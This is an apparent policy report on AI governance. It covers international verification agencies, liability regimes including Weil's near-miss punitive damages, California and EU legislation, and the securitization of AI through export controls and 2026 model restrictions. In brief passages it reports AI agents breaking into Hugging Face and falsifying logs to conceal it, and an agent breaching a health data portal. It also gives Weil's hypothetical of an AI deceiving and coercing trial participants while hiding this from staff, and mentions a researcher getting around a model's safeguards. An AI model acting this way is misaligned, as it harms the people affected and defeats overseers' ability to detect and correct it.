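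A lack of reliable verification methods made agreement even harder. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it onto a few drives. Belfield argues that inspectors should monitor training instead, because it requires huge buildings full of expensive machines. This approach suits large training runs, though most of the tools he described were still proposals or prototypes in 2024.

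Even light monitoring is very limited, although governments could have gone further with existing methods if they had wanted to. An official needs no new cryptography to check whether a company has published the safety policy it promised. Since 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers about how they follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7, but companies choose whether to answer, and the OECD cannot punish a false answer.

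Rivalry is a large part of the reason they did not. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suggested the modest results of the September summit might be about as much as the relationship could bear. He argued that China remains close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept rules that might keep it behind.

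The rivalry also weakens the main incentive in Belfield's plan, access to American chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Still, the offer will not persuade a government that has decided to do without American chips. It might work better on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips and have no comparable industry.

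Informal bodies avoid many of these problems. The United States can join a network or open a dialogue on the president's authority, whereas a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Small groups also move faster, and Ho and colleagues accepted that urgent risks might at first require action by a few leading states. But a later president can withdraw, and such bodies can easily adapt to their members' politics, as the safety institutes' change of name shows.

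### Would strong institutions have been premature?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the leading states broadly agreed on the dangers of nuclear technology by 1957, when the IAEA opened. No such agreement existed on AI in 2023. Belfield replied that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence about AI's dangers. This argument is reasonable, but it also supports governments' decision to assess first and inspect later, if at all.

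Early rules might also have soon become obsolete. Ho and colleagues noted that models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An agency founded in 2023 could have spent years negotiating standards for systems that nobody used any more, or set a threshold that burdened harmless products and missed dangerous ones.

The Secure Chips Agreement would face some objections even if the timing were perfect. Whoever ran it would decide which countries could build advanced AI. Since the chips come from the United States and a handful of its allies, the rest of the world would depend on their goodwill. People who worry about AI-enabled power grabs have reason to fear such an agency, because a government that captured it could hold back its rivals in the name of safety. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chips on its own terms, and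 that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. Countries willing to accept inspection would be better off than they are now, but those that can currently buy chips without it would be worse off.

The main argument against waiting is that inspection regimes take a long time to build. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and states did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency opened. On the same schedule, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach that point around 2040. If the UN panel is right that clear evidence may come too late, governments need to prepare before they agree on how serious the danger is.

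Governments could do some of that without handing power to a new agency. For example, they could pay for trials of Belfield's verification methods and require companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo recommends. Such incidents have already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. None of the new international bodies had the power to make OpenAI explain that breach to Australia.

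## Why have legislatures adopted so little of the liability-first approach to catastrophic AI risk?

People harmed by an AI company can already try to sue it, and courts can order the company to hand over documents and pay for the damage it causes, without a treaty or a new agency. Supporters of a liability-first approach want to build AI regulation around this power. Since 2024, legislatures have written some liability rules for AI, mostly for chatbots and defective software, but none seems to have enacted a rule designed for catastrophes.

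### How liability works

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, from car accidents to faulty products. Most claims rest on negligence, so the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger must identify something a careful developer would have done differently. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts do not count leaving the system unbuilt as a reasonable precaution.

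Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. The law already treats unusually dangerous activities this way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger. Someone injured by the tiger does not have to prove that the cage was badly made.

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay damages. Insurers also charge risky customers more and refuse to cover the riskiest, so a law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would give insurers some influence over which systems developers release.

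Liability is meant to address the externalities that worried Dafoe in 2018, since a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to weigh that harm against its profits. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can say how much risk a particular training run adds. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore prefers to make developers pay after an accident, when investigators can often trace the harm to one system.

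### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Nobody can sue after human extinction. Even a disaster that left the courts working could bankrupt the developer, and victims would then recover only a fraction of their losses. Because a company cannot lose more than its assets, it has no financial reason to care whether the damage it risks is ten times or a thousand times what it owns.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs. Developers of advanced AI would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. If a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far worse, a jury would also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

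Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The participants become seriously ill and sue. The calculation goes like this:

1. The 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, so the developer owes $10 million in compensation.
2. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion.
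3. The expected damage from that risk was 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. The developer pays $2 billion in punitive damages, so each participant receives $20 million as well as the original $100,000.

Several groups of victims might sue over the same system, so Weil gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

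S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the amount added to one plaintiff's award, and N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the harm the plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1, but if they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the system's victims.

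Suppose the trial participants suffered a quarter of the compensable harm, and precautions for them would have reduced the catastrophic risk half as much as precautions for the average victim. Together they would receive $2 billion × ¼ × ½, or $250 million, and the other victims would share the rest. Without the factor of ½, a developer could reduce the damages it owes by preventing small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the larger danger.

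The award also has to reflect how likely a near miss was. If there was a 10% chance that the system would reveal its flaws in this way, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. For the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's formula produces this figure if CT is the harm that somebody could have expected before release. But he also suggests that a jury could use the harm the system actually did, which would cut the charge by nine-tenths.

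### Would the money be there?

A $20 billion award would strain private insurance. Weil said on the AXRP podcast, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that policies tended not to exceed around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that American regulators use as the value of a life. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover.

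Strict liability may also be the wrong rule for a company that a disaster would bankrupt. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has to decide how much to spend on safety when it could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last column of the table adds the cost of safety to the developer's own expected loss under strict liability, which can never exceed its assets.

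| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The public would be safest under the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable developer would save money by choosing the basic one. Under negligence, if courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer could adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive regime, but on these numbers the encouragement is too weak, because the regime costs $200 million and a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100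 million.

Richer developers have more reason to be careful. A strictly liable company would prefer the comprehensive regime to the advanced one if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. That exceeds both estimates of what insurers could cover but is far below OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026. So the threat of bankruptcy is a weaker objection to strict liability than it would be if every developer were a small start-up. Still, much of a company's market value could vanish after a disaster, before victims collected anything.

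Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a model. There, the operator alone is liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. The cap and the single defendant keep the risk insurable.

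Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears the losses above the cap. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He would require developers to carry more insurance as their systems gained dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough of their own money.

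### Could a court work out the risk?

Weil's example depends heavily on the 0.2% figure. If the jury believed an expert who put the risk at 0.002%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the probability that the system could take it and the probability that it would. Adding up the expected harm from every route gives a minimum value for N. The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer could have known at release, so the evaluators may use the accident to decide which dangers to study but not to raise the probabilities.

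Plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares in them. Their organisations also depend on the companies for access to models, so testers who testify for a plaintiff could lose future work.

Weil responds to doubts about juries by arguing that their estimates only need to be roughly right on average, because developers will respond to the damages they expect to pay. He also points out that a regulator has to make the same kind of estimate, at least implicitly, before any accident has provided new information.

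The comparison with regulators is persuasive. The argument about averages is weaker, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose half of juries would award $100 million and the other half $3.9 billion. The average award would be correct, at $2 billion, but a developer with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay only $550 million.

American law on punitive damages is a further obstacle. They normally require malice or recklessness, which is hard to prove after most accidents. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Trout calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages and doubts that it would show developers clearly enough which risks to reduce. Weil accepts that legislatures are more likely than courts to make the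 change. A statute could remove the malice requirement, but it would still have to satisfy the Constitution. Judges might accept a high ratio more readily if a legislature had explained the reason for it.

### Causation, delay and the case for earlier rules

Some AI harms have a long chain of causes. If one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third sells it, Weil would let the victim sue any company whose part was abnormally dangerous. But he sees no way to make Meta pay if Chinese companies learn from one of its open models, OpenAI speeds up in response, and OpenAI's next system then hurts somebody. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds that many governments are immune from lawsuits and that officials care more about politics than damages. Liability would therefore do little to stop a head of state from using AI to seize power.

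Lawsuits are also slow, and delay can make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that has caused a ruinous accident may rationally "gamble for resurrection" while it waits for the verdict. Because it would otherwise go bankrupt, it may rush out a risky product that could earn enough to pay the damages.

Liability can also discourage research into danger. A developer that investigates how its model might help make a biological weapon creates evidence for anyone who later sues. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because governments rely on AI companies to discover many risks. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or fail to hire independent auditors, but doubts these measures would be enough.

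To address delay, Weil proposes that legislatures announce the rules before the first disaster. Compulsory insurance would also make developers start paying as soon as they release a system. But he concedes that his scheme works poorly if catastrophes arrive without near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks very much like the kind of near miss he had in mind, because AI agents attacked a real company and concealed what they had done. That supports his approach, though other dangers may give no such warning.

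The alternative to liability is to make developers follow safety rules before anything goes wrong. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discussed what tort law could do before and after such rules existed. Weil objected to the paper's view of tort law as a "gap-filler". He argued that regulators don't know which rules would make frontier AI safe, and that strict liability would give developers a reason to discover new precautions, whereas rules mostly enforce familiar ones.

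In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, arguing that dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging, and he wanted independent experts to have legal power to check developers' work in advance. Weil's position, which he calls "a bit of a hybrid", partly resembles this because compulsory insurance would also require developers to get someone's permission before release.

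### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most prominent American attempt to attach liability to catastrophic AI risk. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If a violation led to death, injury or other serious harm, the state attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty.

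The bill would have been much milder than Weil's proposal. It capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, so a first penalty for a model with $100 million of computing costs could not exceed $10 million. Its standard of reasonable care was close to ordinary negligence, and it gave victims no new right to sue over catastrophes.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic cautiously favoured the final text after legislators made some of the changes it had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that a threshold based on size would miss smaller dangerous models while burdening large ones used for harmless tasks. He did not single out liability in his veto message, and he agreed that bad actors should face clear consequences.

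California later adopted a narrow liability rule, AB 316. Since January 2026, the law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

### Europe revised its old law and abandoned the new one

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made claims easier to prove rather than imposing strict liability. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

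The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it in October. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at the Paris summit on the day the Commission adopted its plans, but officials must have drafted them earlier. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) observes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

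Opposition inside Europe is easier to document. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, linked the lack of agreement to the technology industry's push for simpler rules. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, worried about overlap with new product rules but thought there were enough gaps to justify continuing.

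The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The law firm Reed Smith thought that these rules and ordinary civil law should suffice.

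Europe has adopted part of the liability-first approach through its revised Product Liability Directive, which AI developers may find costly. The directive had the advantage of updating a strict product liability system that dated from 1985 and that courts and lawyers were already used to applying.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is not well suited to catastrophes. Companies cannot claim under it, and it does not cover property used only for business, so a power company could not use it to recover the cost of an AI-assisted attack on its grid. It does not require developers to carry insurance or make them pay for near misses. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. That defence could apply to the poorly understood dangers that Weil most wants developers to investigate.

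### American bills after the veto

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill had a sponsor from each party, and recent cases of teenagers who died after talking to chatbots gave it urgency. It will still expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it, and Durbin is retiring.

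Rhode Island has considered a strict-liability bill that is closer to Weil's approach. Weil strongly supported the first version in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), and legislators returned to the idea the next year with *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). Under that bill, a developer would pay for an injury, however careful the developer had been, if its AI did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it.

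The bill's exceptions are large. Its rule would not apply if a user intended the harmful conduct or caused it by negligence, so it would not cover a terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon. It would mainly cover systems that misbehave on their own. A developer would also have an absolute defence if the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. That defence would extend to claims under existing law, so the bill could leave some victims worse off than they are now. The bill does not provide punitive damages for near misses or require insurance.

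Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, called strict liability "unprecedented and inappropriate" for AI development in his testimony (2026). He argued that the rule normally applies to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 8052* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February 2026, but no votes. A similar New York bill would apply when a model that cost more than $100 million injures someone who was not using it. That bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

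Illinois legislators have considered limiting liability instead. SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", even if they had been careless, provided that they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that OpenAI backed the bill. According to BillTrack50, a developer could satisfy the safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

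Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety plans and report catastrophic risks. The liability provisions in SB 3261 concern injuries to children. Another Illinois bill, HB 5044, would let people sue chatbot providers under strict product liability, and EPIC (2026) testified for it in May.

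### What happened to SB 813's legal shield

California's SB 813 lost its original protection from lawsuits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version would have let private organisations chosen by the state attorney general certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers an affirmative defence against certain claims. A developer could have used this defence to defeat a lawsuit even after its system had hurt somebody.

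Newsom signed a very different bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer may use an audit as evidence of reasonable care, but the plaintiff can still win. Hiring an auditor is voluntary, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to develop the criteria for approving auditors.

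The change leaves existing liability unchanged. It also gives developers a reason to buy audits as long as liability depends on negligence. Under strict liability, an audit would help a developer less in court, because the developer would owe damages even if it had been careful.

### Courts have no sponsor

Companies that might have to pay damages had a reason to lobby, and TechNet and OpenAI did. The future victims of an AI catastrophe do not know who they are, so they cannot organise. In chatbot cases, families who have already lost a child can testify, hire lawyers and attract reporters. This probably explains much of why there are many chatbot bills and few about catastrophes, though legislators may also find a past injury easier to assess.

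The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI auditing, as the source of the bill. Fathom had a reason to keep supporting the bill even without the liability shield, because it could still get much of what it wanted, a state programme for approving auditors. No comparable organisation has promoted Weil's near-miss damages. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil was still presenting them alongside strict liability and insurance, and described him as a regular adviser to legislators.

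No agency would clearly have been responsible for the policy. State insurance departments could supervise compulsory insurance, but they would need somebody else to measure what an AI system can do. Attorneys general could bring some cases, as SB 1047 envisaged. Courts would do most of the work of applying strict liability, and no official would gain a new office or budget by campaigning for it.

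Courts have a mandate, staff and money, so ordinary negligence claims against AI companies already have an institutional home. But judges cannot seek out cases or announce in advance how they will treat a catastrophe that nobody has sued over. Private lawyers might eventually sponsor near-miss damages, since a firm that took a third of the $2.01 billion award in Weil's example would earn $670 million. No lawyer can earn that fee until a court or legislature recognises such damages, though, and for now lawyers can make money from injuries that existing law covers. Near-miss damages remain at step 2 on the scale of uptake because Weil has worked out how they would operate, but neither SB 1047 nor the Rhode Island bill included them.

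## Do proposals need to make sense to security agencies?

Near-miss damages would not give any official a new office or budget. Security agencies already have offices and budgets, and their job is to act on dangers before anybody gets hurt. So a proposal may find a home in government more easily if defence, intelligence or export-control officials can recognise it as protection against a threat.

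Political scientists call the process that turns an issue into a security matter "securitization". The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It argues that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody persuades others to treat it as one, and that a real danger is not enough by itself.

### The parts of the theory

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells break the theory into five parts:

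- The securitizing actor, often a political leader, declares a threat.
- The referent object is whatever the actor wants to protect, traditionally the nation-state.
- The existential threat is the danger to that object's survival.
- The audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts or rejects the claim.
- Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or a sudden ban on trade, follow if the audience accepts.

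*High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on AI and geopolitics, adds that people are easier to convince of a threat when they have no direct experience of the technology. Few voters have handled a data-centre chip, for example, while people who use a chatbot every day have their own opinion of it.

Later scholars argued that officials can also securitize an issue through routine work, such as permits and surveillance, without a dramatic declaration. Their argument is relevant to some of the events of 2026.

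### Chip export controls, step by step

The American chip controls of October 2022 follow the original theory closely.

1. **Actor.** In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier policy had aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead.
2. **Object and threat.** The Commerce Department wanted to protect American national security. It said China could use advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.
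3. **Audience.** Politicians in both parties already saw China as a rival. Congress had also passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, so the department did not need a new vote. Allies were a second audience, and in early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.
4. **Exceptional measures.** On 7 October the department began requiring licences to sell China chips above certain performance limits. It also stopped Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories without permission. The rules took effect within two weeks, and the public could comment only afterwards.

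Nvidia designed a slower chip for China that fell just below the US export limits, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later.

The theory describes this case well, but it would have been hard to use it to predict the outcome, because the main evidence that the audience accepted the threat is that the controls went ahead. The controls also had a practical advantage, since officials had few sellers to watch. As Belfield pointed out in his plan for an international agency, very few companies make advanced chips.

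### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American safety institutes are a different test because they began with broad aims and changed their names in 2025. According to eWeek, the British institute's stated goal in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. The US Commerce Department wanted its institute to develop standards for testing AI and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers study emerging risks and known harms.

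| | Kept | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing of frontier models; chemical, biological and cyber risks; risks from the models themselves | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse; work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory | Bias; the government also ruled out a focus on freedom of speech |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary testing with companies; its place inside the standards agency; cyber, biological and chemical risks | Foreign influence through adversaries' AI; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content; the broad language about safety |

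The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, announced the British changes. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both men had reason to stress continuity, but some evidence supports them. Ten days later, a written statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) still warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In December 2025 the institute published findings on people who turn to AI for emotional support, which is not a traditional security subject.

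Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the American centre would now focus on "demonstrable risks". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that others had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. He evidently accepted security as a reason to test models but not to regulate them. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

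The renaming therefore changed the secondary parts of each mandate more than the main ones. The clearest loss in Britain was bias. A hiring model that rejects qualified women, for example, does serious harm, but there is no attacker for a security agency to catch or deter.

### The 2026 restrictions on releasing models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. A hacker could use those flaws to break into computers, and the Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI developers alone, began to reconsider. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up the following process:

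1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, works with other agencies on secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
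4. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30-day government access to frontier models. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order creates no compulsory licence, but the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it built "significant institutional architecture".

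Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. The order included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. Another report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this claim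 relied on a single source. The department never published its letter, so outsiders could not check its reasons.

The legal argument was that the models might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as novel for the Commerce Department to treat access to a model as an export. The department had used the same kind of company-specific letter to restrict Nvidia's chip sales in August 2022, shortly before the chip rule.

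On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI, which had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

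The audience is harder to identify here than the actor, the threat or the exceptional measure. Congress did not vote on the controls, and the public never saw the letter. The companies complied, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said he disliked the government picking customers. But a company may obey an order because it fears punishment, without accepting that the threat is real. The episode fits the later version of the theory better, because officials used existing paperwork to make AI models a security matter.

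### What researchers found in official documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI and security. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the media, labelled passages with 30 codes such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared and overlapped.

Some government bodies described an enemy and an urgent threat, while others described risks for officials to manage with ordinary rules. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes in that report and 43.7% in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, but 1.60% in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codes in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report.

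Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each body's job shapes its language, although the president's politics may also matter. Most of the scientists' statements, by contrast, described humanity rather than the United States as needing protection, which scholars call "macrosecuritization". The study's main weakness is its small, hand-picked sample. It also shows how people described AI, but not whether their descriptions caused any policy.

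In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their software scored pairs of words that appeared within 15 words of each other, with higher scores for pairs that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

| | Words closest to "safety" | Score | How officials treat AI, on the study's reading |
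|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | A product to certify |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | A system to make reliable |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | Infrastructure that must support social order |

In the American documents, "security" ranked only tenth among the words associated with "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so in Chinese the question of whether a safety proposal also suits security officials hardly arises. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments can agree on "AI safety" while regulating quite different things.

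They acknowledge that policy documents may not match what officials do. Their American sample also includes Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the sample is a poor guide to American policy in 2026. The European result is more useful for explaining why proposals find institutional homes, because it suggests that a bureaucracy used to certifying machinery and medical devices can recognise some AI dangers without first framing them as security threats.

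### Testing the explanation

If fit with security agencies decides which proposals succeed, proposals with an obvious enemy should do well and the rest should struggle.

| Proposal | Where the threat comes from | What governments did | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | China's military | Made them binding in the US | Yes |
| Evaluations | Hackers, weapon-makers and AI itself | Created institutes in the UK and US; made testing binding in the EU | Partly |
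| Protection of model weights | Thieves and spies | Made it binding in the EU | Partly |
| Company frontier safety policies | Misuse and AI itself | Made them binding in California, after companies had adopted them | No |
| Global cap on computing power | AI itself | Nothing | No |
| Safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs | A country's own leaders, among others | Gave no agency the job | Only with an extra condition |
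| Windfall clause; near-miss damages | No attacker | Nothing | Yes |

The European Union's binding rules on testing and model weights come from a law modelled largely on product safety regulation. A security agency may have helped these ideas advance elsewhere, but the EU did not need one to make them law.

Company frontier safety policies are a clearer exception. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write their own. No security agency ordered them to. California later made its attorney general, who is not a security official, responsible for enforcement. But the policies deal mostly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the first two are familiar to any defence ministry. Their focus on security subjects may therefore have helped them, even though security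 agencies played little part.

The global cap has the opposite problem. It addresses a threat to all of humanity, but defence ministries protect individual states from each other, and humanity as a whole has no equivalent. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet no government adopted the cap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that such appeals on behalf of humanity fail mainly because of rivalry between great powers.

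Power grabs are the hardest case to explain. A coup is plainly a security matter, so the simple explanation predicts that security agencies would sponsor work to prevent one, but they did not. This suggests that the threat has to come from somebody other than the people who run the agencies. It can still be domestic, since Britain's institute now studies domestic fraud, and it can come from the state's own employees, since security agencies have long hunted for spies in their own ranks.

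American policy in 2026 is consistent with that condition. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 6 June banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens. The memorandum also let the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. It thus forbids one abuse of state power but makes it riskier for a supplier such as Anthropic to insist on its own limits. *Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) finds that governments in the Gulf states link AI to both modernisation and the survival of the regime. A government that thinks this way will look for threats to its rulers rather than threats that its rulers pose.

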